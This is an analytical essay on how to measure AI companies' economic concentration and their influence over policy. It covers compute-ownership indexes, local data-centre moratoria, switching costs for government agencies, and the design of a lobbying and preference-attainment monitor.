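The compute shares below are the holdings reported in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) divided by a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents. The cloud shares are Synergy Research Group figures from Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) and cover all cloud services, not just AI.

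| Owner | AI compute, end of 2025 | Squared | Cloud spending, third quarter of 2026 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 625 | 16% | 256 |
| Microsoft | 17.5% | 306 | 19% | 361 |
| Amazon | 12.5% | 156 | 26% | 676 |
| Meta | 11.25% | 127 | No cloud business | 0 |
| Oracle | 5% | 25 | 4% | 16 |
| All others | 29% | 0 to 140 | 35% | About 50 |
| Index | | 1,240 to 1,380 | | About 1,360 |

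The range for compute assumes that no other owner is larger than Oracle. Neither index reaches 1,800. Cloud services have become slightly less concentrated, as the five largest providers' squared shares added up to 1,325 in the third quarter of 2026, down from 1,435 a year earlier.

These results are sensitive to how researchers define the market. If only three companies could run a government's secret work and they shared it equally, the index would be 3,333. In a county where only one company wants to build, it would be 10,000.

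Lindblom's argument doesn't depend on concentrated ownership. A thousand small investors who each respond to a tax by building elsewhere would hurt a government as much as one large investor would. So the total amount of investment is a better guide to this automatic kind of power, while the index is more useful for judging whether one company could make a credible threat alone. If the five largest owners all reacted to a rule in the same way, officials would in effect face a single owner with a 71% share, and the index would be above 5,000.

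Owning compute also differs from using it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company, not the AI developer. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, though Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If Oracle builds a data centre because OpenAI has promised to rent it, both companies can influence whether the investment happens, but a table of owners would credit only Oracle.

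The compute estimates are also going out of date quickly. Broadcom makes Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. According to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, by Josh You of Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 40% of all the compute Google held nine months earlier. Some of those chips may have gone to other buyers, such as Anthropic.

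### How much US growth depends on AI?

Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, calculates that business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data centre buildings equalled 2.5% of US output in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. *Fortune* reported in October that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to about $740 billion on capital projects in 2026. Not all of this was for AI or in the United States.

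The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of US output in the first half of 2025 but 92% of its growth. This figure is a poor measure of AI's contribution because it covers all software, and Klein finds that software investment has continued on its pre-ChatGPT path. Total growth was also weak in those months, which makes any one industry's share look large.

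Furman's figure also doesn't allow for imports. The United States imports much of its computer equipment, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate output. A fairer measure is

share of growth = (rise in AI investment − rise in AI-related imports) ÷ rise in total output

If output rises by $1,000 billion and AI investment rises by $300 billion, AI seems to account for 30% of the growth. But if $200 billion of the extra investment was spent on imported equipment, the true share is 10%.

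Klein's figures allow a rough estimate for a more recent period. Suppose US output grew by 10% in dollar terms between the end of 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, and this investment started at its old average of 1.3% of output. For every $100 of output at the start, investment would have risen from $1.30 to $2.75. That $1.45 increase would be about 15% of the $10 growth in output, before subtracting imports, which Klein says are still surging.

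Even 15% would give officials a reason to worry about losing the investment, but it would not show that they had changed any rule. In *The Structural Power of Business as a Causal Hypothesis*, Young (2016) suggests calling a company's place in the economy "structural prominence" and keeping "structural power" for a demonstrated effect on policy. Dahl drew the same distinction between the base of power and power itself. Shares of compute, cloud spending and growth all measure prominence, and so would an index that combined them.

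Young also suggests a way to choose cases. A few companies are far larger than the rest on almost any measure, so researchers can pick them in advance and check whether policymakers anticipate what those companies want. This would stop researchers from calling a company structurally powerful only after it has won.

### Do officials hold back for fear of losing investment?

One test is whether officials mention investment when they weaken or reject a rule. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But his main stated objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of their use. The remark about companies is weak evidence, because he might have made it even if he opposed the bill for other reasons. An internal estimate of lost tax revenue, written before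 any company contacted the governor, would be much stronger evidence. *Structural power in comparative political economy* (Fairfield, 2015) recommends studying structural power together with instrumental power, which includes lobbying. The two are hard to separate without dated records of this kind.

Researchers can also compare places:

Strictness = α + β × Dependence + γ × Party + δ × Income

Dependence could be measured as the share of a county's tax revenue that comes from data centres. If officials avoid regulating data centres for fear of losing that revenue, β should be negative among counties with similar politics and incomes. But companies prefer to build where rules are already loose, which would make β negative even if officials had no such fear. A better study would measure dependence in 2022, before the AI boom, and then look at later changes in the rules. It would also need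 to record how many data centres are close to homes, because residents of counties with more of them have more to complain about.

There may be too few counties that get much of their revenue from data centres to test whether these dependent counties are less likely than others to pause new data centres. If 5% of dependent counties and 10% of others adopted a pause, a study would need about 430 counties in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The United States has over 3,000 counties, but probably far fewer than 430 are dependent.

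A further test is whether companies carry out their threats. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. But Meta did withhold some Llama models from the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation. Both cases concerned access to products, not investment, so they are weak evidence about whether a company would cancel a data centre.

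Counting only the threats that companies carried out would understate how well threats work. Suppose companies make ten threats, officials give in to six, and companies act on one of the other four. Only 10% of the threats were carried out, but 60% worked. Explicit threats are also requests backed by dependence on the companies, so they aren't the purest form of structural power, in which officials give way before anyone says anything.

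### What have local bans on data centres shown?

In 2026 many American communities restricted data centres, which is hard to explain if dependence on investment always leads communities to favour data centre owners. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) cites a Ballotpedia count of 47 local ballot measures decided by November 4. Voters chose tighter control in 46 of them. *Data Centers* (Urbano, 2026) reported that eight more local governments had approved pauses in one week in September, and that Woodford County had adopted Kentucky's first permanent ban.

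Some governments later renewed their pauses. Baltimore County's council extended its pause by a year in September, according to *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County* (Bansil, 2026). In November, the city council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to continue its pause until June 30, 2027.

Officials lose little by making many of these decisions. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes governments acting before any company has proposed a project. A county with no data centre and no offer of one has nothing to lose, so L is close to zero. Ballot measures also tend to appear where opponents are already organised, so 46 out of 47 probably overstates national hostility.

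Prince William County in Virginia is a harder case for the theory, because it already has many data centres. Urbano reported in September that the county was moving to end "by-right" building, which lets companies build in certain zones without special approval. Officials who cared mainly about keeping investment would have had more reason than most to leave the rule alone. But they may have thought that companies already there would put up with stricter rules, in which case L was large but q was small.

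State governments were more cautious. On July 14, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide pause. It applies to sites drawing at least 50 megawatts and can last up to a year while the state writes new rules (Jackson and Bernard, 2026, *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*). In August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause building, but governors and state lawmakers hesitated to follow New York (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). A month later, *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (Heatmap News, 2026) considered which states might act next.

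This difference between levels of government fits the theory. A state gains from investment anywhere within its borders, while the residents of one town put up with most of the noise. But the difference could also arise by chance. The United States has nearly 39,000 counties, cities and townships, so most states would contain at least one pause even if only a tiny share of local governments wanted one. Researchers should compare the share of local governments that acted with the share of states that did. They should also ask whether the hesitant governors were worried about investment, agreed with the companies or doubted that they had the legal power.

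Companies' secrecy is weak evidence against structural power. Jackson and Bernard mention guidance from Cuyahoga County, Ohio, on spotting data centre applications that use vague descriptions such as "light industrial". A company that expected officials to welcome its investment would have less reason to hide what it was building, though it might still want to keep its plans from competitors or landowners.

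### Did the fall in AI shares provide a test?

An outside event that suddenly reduced AI investment would help to show whether officials regulate more when they have less investment to lose. The Philadelphia index of chip companies' shares fell by about a quarter in October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. But this may not count as an outside event, because politics was one of its possible causes. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. If share prices fell because investors expected regulation, a researcher who found stricter rules afterwards could wrongly conclude that the fall had caused them.

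The timing also makes it hard to link the market drop to these policy decisions. The Nasdaq's sharpest drop came on November 5, two days after voters had decided dozens of ballot measures on data centres. Edmond extended its pause four days after the drop, but had adopted it long before. A fall in share prices also doesn't necessarily reduce investment, because companies may continue with projects they have already paid for.

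Comparing counties would be more promising than looking at national trends. Some counties were waiting for projects from companies that rely on borrowing, and others for projects from companies that can pay out of profits. If financing became harder only for the companies that borrow, researchers could check whether the counties waiting for their projects changed their rules more than the other counties did.

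Researchers would need to predict the direction of the change before it happens. Officials who think a project can't be saved have less to lose from strict rules, but officials who think it can may offer better terms. Without a record of which projects could still be saved, either result would seem to support the theory. Most state legislatures won't meet until January 2027, so there is still time to write down the predictions.

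### When governments need the compute themselves

A government can also depend on compute for its own work, such as storing records or running AI models, separately from any dependence on investment. A country that rents cloud services from abroad but has few data centres may find it hard to punish its supplier, even though the supplier adds little to the country's growth. A county may get much of its tax revenue from the owner of a large data centre without buying any of the owner's services.

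Government contracts are the best place to start. Researchers could record each supplier's share of an agency's computing, how long each contract lasts, and whether the agency can move its data and software to another supplier. They should record cloud services and AI models separately. Large cloud companies host models from several developers, so an agency could stop using Anthropic's models and still depend on Amazon's cloud.

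Switching costs show how much a supplier could exploit this position. They include moving data, retraining staff and paying for two systems during the change. Suppose switching would cost an agency $15 million, and the agency plans to use the new system for five years. Its current supplier could charge up to $3 million a year more than an equally good rival before switching would save the agency money. If the rival charges $10 million a year, that is a 30% premium.

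Switching AI suppliers takes time as well as money. The US Defense Department's break with Anthropic gives a rough estimate of how much time. About seven months separated the February order to stop using the company's products from the planned end of its classified work in October. Court rulings and negotiations may have slowed the move, so a determined agency could perhaps have done it faster.

Researchers counting alternative suppliers should include only those that could take over in time. A company that needs 18 months of security vetting can't help an agency that must switch in six. Governments may also try to reduce their dependence before any dispute. Network World reports that Denmark is looking to move AI and other work away from American providers, particularly Microsoft and Google. How long this takes and how much it costs would show how dependent Denmark was. Researchers could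 then test whether that dependence had influenced policy by checking whether Danish officials became stricter with these companies once Denmark had other suppliers available.

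## How could influence be tracked over time as economic power concentrates?

The five largest owners of AI chips raised their combined share of the world's AI compute from 63% to 71% in about two years. To find out whether their influence over policy is rising too, researchers would have to measure it the same way every year. Nobody appears to do this for AI yet, but there is a plan for an index, and researchers could learn some lessons from monitors of climate and tobacco lobbying.

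### The AI Power Disparity Index

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed plan. It covers four groups: the technology sector, governments, universities, and civil society, which includes the general public as well as campaign groups. Each group can have power over the other three, so there are 12 relationships to measure. The paper describes each one using four dimensions from Dahl's 1957 article.

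| Dimension | Meaning | Invented example: a cloud company and a legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Resources that the first actor could use | Money and data centres |
| Means | How it uses them | Lobbying |
| Scope | What the second actor might do in response | Drop an audit requirement |
| Degree | How far the chance of that response changes | From 0.2 to 0.5 |

They also include what it costs one actor to exert power and what it costs the other to comply or refuse.

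Degree is the same quantity as Dahl's M, which makes it by far the hardest of the four to measure. The plan uses rough substitutes, such as the number of an actor's press releases as a sign of its efforts to set the agenda, although that number measures means rather than degree.

Kim and colleagues recommend using the Delphi method to choose the indicators. Experts from all four groups answer questions anonymously, the organisers summarise the answers, and the experts then revise their own. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing. Anonymity helps because a campaigner might otherwise defer to a famous computer scientist. However, experts can agree on an indicator and still be wrong about what it measures.

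The plan follows ten steps from a 2008 handbook by the OECD and the European Commission:

1. Define the concept.
2. Choose the data.
3. Fill in missing values.
4. Study how the indicators relate to one another.
5. Put them on a common scale.
6. Weight and combine them.
7. Test how much the result depends on these choices.
8. Break the index back down into its parts.
9. Compare it with other measures.
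10. Present the results.

Kim and colleagues published their index as a concept and completed only the first step, and nobody appears to have built it since. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) reports pilot results for an AI Pluralism Index, but that index scores how much say people have over an AI provider's systems, not the provider's influence over policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025) is more relevant because it records companies' lobbying. However, it relies largely on news reports, and the institute itself campaigns for stricter rules.

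### Is one number enough?

Suppose a researcher scores AI companies from 0 to 100 on three measures and combines the scores into an index. All the figures are invented.

| Measure | 2026 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 40 | 70 |
| Access | 50 | 60 |
| Preference attainment | 60 | 40 |
| Index with equal weights | 50 | 57 |
| Index with 60% of the weight on preference attainment | 54 | 50 |

Equal weights are defensible because nobody knows which measure matters most. Extra weight on preference attainment is also defensible because it is the only one of the three that concerns policy itself. Yet influence seems to rise on the first index and fall on the second. If preference attainment has weight w and the other two measures share the rest equally, the index changes by

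20 − 40w

so the trend reverses when w passes 0.5.

The OECD and the European Commission call the weights in an index "essentially value judgements", even when they are equal. Changing the weights doesn't always change the result. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) scores countries' laws on misinformation and gives imprisonment five times the weight of an order to publish a correction, but equal weights produced the same overall regional pattern. Weights could matter more in an index of influence. Its measures can easily move in opposite directions, because companies often spend more when they are losing.

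The handbook also criticises indexes that mix inputs with outputs, such as an innovation index that adds research spending to the number of new products. A lobbying index would have this problem if it combined spending and access, which are inputs, with preference attainment, which is an output. A company that spent twice as much to get the same result would score higher, although it had become less effective.

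Putting the measures on a common scale causes another problem. A popular formula is

score = 100 × (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

If lobbying spending is $10 million in 2024 and $20 million in 2026, the score for 2026 is 100. If spending then reaches $30 million in 2028, the score for 2026 drops to 50, although nothing about 2026 has changed.

A panel that reports each indicator separately avoids all three problems. In the invented example, it would show that companies spent more, had more access and got less of what they wanted. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* marks several of its steps as valid for such panels too, such as defining the concept and choosing the indicators, but not rescaling, weighting or combining them.

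The best argument for a single index over a panel of indicators is that the public and the press can follow one number more easily. A panel also lets people quote only the indicator that suits them, though its publishers can limit this by announcing in advance which combination of results would worry them.

### Designing a monitor

InfluenceMap's *LobbyMap Methodology* describes a platform that already tracks corporate influence on climate policy. By September 2024 it covered about 600 companies and 300 industry associations. It scores each company separately on its own positions, its trade associations' positions and how actively it lobbies, though it also combines the first two scores into a letter grade. LobbyMap updates its priority profiles every week and those of less active organisations once a year.

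An AI monitor could copy much of this, with two changes. InfluenceMap judges companies' positions against the findings of the UN's climate science panel, but AI policy has no comparable agreed targets. The monitor should therefore record whether a company wants a provision to be stricter or looser, without judging that position. InfluenceMap also says it does not assess a company's effect on particular decisions, so an AI monitor would need to record outcomes too.

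Each January, researchers would compile a register of the bills, agency rules, draft standards and spending decisions due in the coming year, then draw a random sample to avoid picking only famous fights. For state bills, they could start from the Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data's *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker*, which covers all 50 states and separates bills mainly about AI from those that only touch on it.

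Recording evidence before a policy decision is much easier than reconstructing it later. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 1,260 AI policies and tried to separate what people knew before each decision from what they learned afterwards, but 229 of the earlier events they kept cited analyses published after the date of the bill.

The register should also include each decision's expected outcome. Le and colleagues tested ways of predicting whether 99 bills had passed. Predictions based only on whether a bill was before the US Congress were 86% accurate, with passed and failed bills weighted equally, compared with 80% for a language model that read the bill's text. A company's success therefore means little unless it is compared with the usual passage rate. If 97% of federal AI bills fail, a company that opposes 50 of them should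 expect about 48 to fail even if it has no influence.

Researchers would record what each company wants from each provision before the outcome is clear, and apply the same rules to safety groups, unions and consumer organisations. Older data show that this is possible on a large scale. *Large-N Bill Positions Data from MapLight.org* (2020) describes about 130,000 positions that organisations took on bills in Congress between 2005 and 2018, though the coverage depends on how MapLight's staff did their research. *CHORUS* contains over 13 million positions on bills in 17 state legislatures over 25 years.

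It will sometimes be unclear whether a policy helps or harms an organisation. When two of Le and colleagues' coders judged 90 pairs of policies and organisations, they agreed on only 72% of them (κ = 0.60). Where both saw a clear benefit or harm, they agreed on the direction 95% of the time. The main difficulty was deciding whether a policy had a clear effect on the organisation at all. The monitor should leave unclear cases out of its main result and publish how many there were.

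**Comparison industries.** Drug makers, banks and cryptocurrency companies would show whether a trend is specific to AI:

AI-specific change = change for AI companies − change for the comparison industry

If AI companies' success rate rises by 12 percentage points and drug makers' rises by nine, only three points are specific to AI. The rest may reflect a government that is friendlier to business. Cryptocurrency is a useful comparison because it is also a young industry, and the Campaign Legal Center argues that AI donors are copying the crypto industry's election strategy. But some of the same investors fund both industries. If those investors gain influence over both, the comparison will hide that gain, so the monitor should report each industry separately.

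The 2020–2022 average would make a good baseline for AI lobbying in Washington, if researchers recount every year using the same rule. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reports that this lobbying was fairly steady in those years, then grew from 1,672 lobbyists at the end of 2022 to 6,110 in 2025. The 6,110 figure probably counts people with several clients more than once. In Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026), the study behind these numbers, 1,448 lobbyists make up 30% of the total, which implies only about 4,800.

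Preference attainment needs a later baseline, perhaps 2025–2026, because governments made few decisions about AI before then. The monitor could not show any influence companies gained before that baseline.

Some indicators can follow the release of official data, but others need people to read and compare documents.

| Indicator | Update |
|---|---|
| Lobbying spending and number of lobbyists | Quarterly |
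| Election spending | Quarterly, and more often before elections |
| Published meetings with officials | Quarterly |
| Public contracts and money committed | Quarterly |
| Estimates of who owns AI compute | Quarterly |
| Preference attainment, by provision | Yearly |
| Options missing from the agenda | Yearly |
| Job moves and research funding | Yearly |
| Comments accepted by standards committees | Yearly, where committees publish them |

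### What would count as a warning?

The monitor's publishers should set the criteria before they have any results. A reasonable warning would require all of the following:

- AI companies' success rises as economic power becomes more concentrated.
- Several independent methods show the rise.
- It remains after researchers exclude issues on which the public and the companies agree.

The first criterion should be applied carefully because almost everything about AI has grown since 2022, and any two rising trends will correlate even if neither affects the other. Researchers should instead check whether the companies whose share of compute or revenue grew most then became more successful at influencing policy than those whose share stayed the same.

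For the second criterion, indicators taken from the same lobbying reports should count as one method. Support would be stronger if it combined a rise in preference attainment relative to other industries with either a natural experiment (such as lobbyists losing their contacts when a legislator leaves) or process tracing of several decisions.

An invented example shows why the third criterion matters. The table gives the share of decisions on which companies got what they wanted.

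| Decisions | 2026 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Public and companies agree | 14 of 20 (70%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Public and companies disagree | 16 of 40 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All | 30 of 60 (50%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |

The companies' overall success rate rises by ten points, but only because they agree with the public more often. Their success rate when they disagree with the public doesn't change.

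This comparison should not be used to estimate how responsive officials are to each side, because restricting the data to disagreements could bring back the Simpson's paradox that Enns found in Gilens's work. Researchers should also separate proposals that companies supported from those they opposed, because most proposals fail regardless of who opposes them.

Detecting a rise in companies' influence would take years. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 55% in companies' success rate on disputed issues, researchers need about 170 decisions in each of the two periods being compared. With 60 disputed decisions a year, each period would last about three years. Quarterly figures arrive sooner, but they mostly measure companies' efforts to influence policy. A sudden jump in them would be a good reason to trace how a few recent decisions were made, but it wouldn't be enough to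 conclude that influence has risen.

Several patterns would count against growing influence:

- Companies' success stays flat or falls while their spending and economic power rise.
- Drug makers and banks gain just as much.
- The largest AI companies do no better than small ones.
- The gains disappear when another party takes power, which would suggest that the previous government simply shared the companies' views.

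Publishers should report these results as prominently as they would report a warning. Even if all the warning criteria are met, the companies may not have captured their regulators, since the policies the companies won could still serve the public.

### How the monitor could fail

Companies that know which channels researchers watch can use others. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports the Campaign Legal Center's allegation that two super PACs in the Leading the Future network each sent more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware corporations, which had registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses. Super PACs can also delay disclosing their donors. According to the Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, a super PAC called Lead Left spent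 over $2.4 million on advertisements in Democratic primaries and used reporting deadlines to keep its funders secret until after the votes. The center says this tactic is currently legal.

A fall in reported activity is therefore weak evidence that companies are lobbying less, and a company's absence from the records is weak evidence that it lobbies little. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) found no lobbying reports between 2008 and 2025 for 185 of 836 companies. It infers that they spent no more than the reporting thresholds, which are now $16,000 a quarter for a company's own lobbying and $3,500 for an outside firm. But much lobbying goes unregistered, so some of these companies may have spent more.

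Researchers can estimate how much they are missing if they have two separate lists of the same activity. Suppose officials' diaries show 80 meetings with AI companies, the companies' own records show 60, and 40 appear in both. If the lists are independent, the estimated total is

80 × 60 / 40 = 120

The two lists together contain only 100 different meetings, so about 20 are missing from both. The true number will be higher if officials and companies leave out the same sensitive meetings.

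Funders may also want a particular result. For the *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025), campaign groups scored 100 countries with support from Bloomberg Philanthropies and the Gates Foundation, which both fund tobacco control. New Zealand fell from 2nd place to 53rd, and RNZ's *'Most deteriorated'* (2025) lists the repeal of the country's "smokefree generation" laws among the main reasons. The repeal may well have pleased tobacco companies, but a government can repeal a law for its own reasons, so counting the repeal as interference assumes the influence that the index is supposed to measure.

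A project that monitors the AI industry's influence on policy could be biased for or against the industry. Kim and colleagues suggest that Stanford's AI Index could host their own index, but the AI Index's supporters include Google and OpenAI. Money from a group that campaigns for AI regulation would raise the same concern. Funders with opposing interests and no veto over the results would help, as would having people with different views of the industry code the data, and publishing the data so that critics can reanalyse it.

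Public consultations are especially easy to flood. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced millions of them, and a college student on the other side of the debate had submitted millions more. Language models can now word every comment differently, so removing duplicates, as Tran and colleagues did, will catch fewer mass campaigns. Researchers should count distinct arguments and verifiable organisations rather than comments.

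AI also makes it cheaper to follow bills, draft amendments and write to officials. This could help a small charity as much as a large company. Either way, the number of letters and submissions will rise, but that won't necessarily mean the senders have more influence.

The same tools make lobbying easier to detect. Le and colleagues trained a small language model to identify which of 12 types of organisation a policy would affect, and whether it would help or harm them. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.62 on the first task and 0.85 on the second. It would need a lot of human checking, though newer models would probably do better.

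AI developers could also gain influence when officials ask their models for policy options. In one of Le and colleagues' simulations, AI agents took a proposed action 36% of the time after another agent had argued for it, 41% of the time when it merely appeared as an option, and 6% of the time with neither. Human officials may behave quite differently, but if they rely on AI models, an option that a model omits may get little attention. The monitor could put the same policy questions to the leading models every quarter and record which options each one omits.

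### Which disclosure rules would help most?

Better records would solve some of these problems, though each change has a cost.

| Change | What researchers would gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying reports give the client's position on each bill and a rough amount spent on it | Dated positions and much better spending figures | More paperwork, and opponents learn the client's strategy |
| Legislators and senior officials publish all meetings with lobbyists | Comparable figures on access | Staff time, and some conversations move to intermediaries |
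| Groups that spend on elections name their major donors before the vote | Which interests pay for each side | Donors may face harassment or stop giving |
| Political committees name the final recipients of large payments | What the money bought | Suppliers that work for both parties may lose clients |
| Standards committees publish members' employers and clients | Which companies have seats | Some experts may leave |

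The first change would probably help most, because researchers can't score a company's success without knowing its position, and the company already knows what it wants. The records in CHORUS show that collecting positions is practical in at least some states. Companies could still give vague answers, so the form should ask about specific provisions.

The most developed proposals are for donor disclosure. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter rules on political money, supports the DISCLOSE Act and the Honest Ads Act. These would require all groups that spend on federal campaigns to name their major donors, and would extend campaign finance rules to online advertisements. The Supreme Court upheld donor disclosure for election spending 8–1 in *Citizens United*, the 2010 case that allowed unlimited corporate spending. But in 2021 it struck down a California rule that required charities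 to give the state their major donors' names, so a disclosure law that reaches far beyond elections could fail in court.

To make influence trackable over time, both sides of the AI debate would have to disclose more about their political funding. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises groups that favour regulation for using money from undisclosed donors. It also reports that Perplexity, an AI company that can't spend on elections because it is a government contractor, gave $100,000 to Leading the Future through a legally separate company. Disclosure rules would need to cover super PACs, the nonprofits that pass money to them, companies, and executives who give in their own names.
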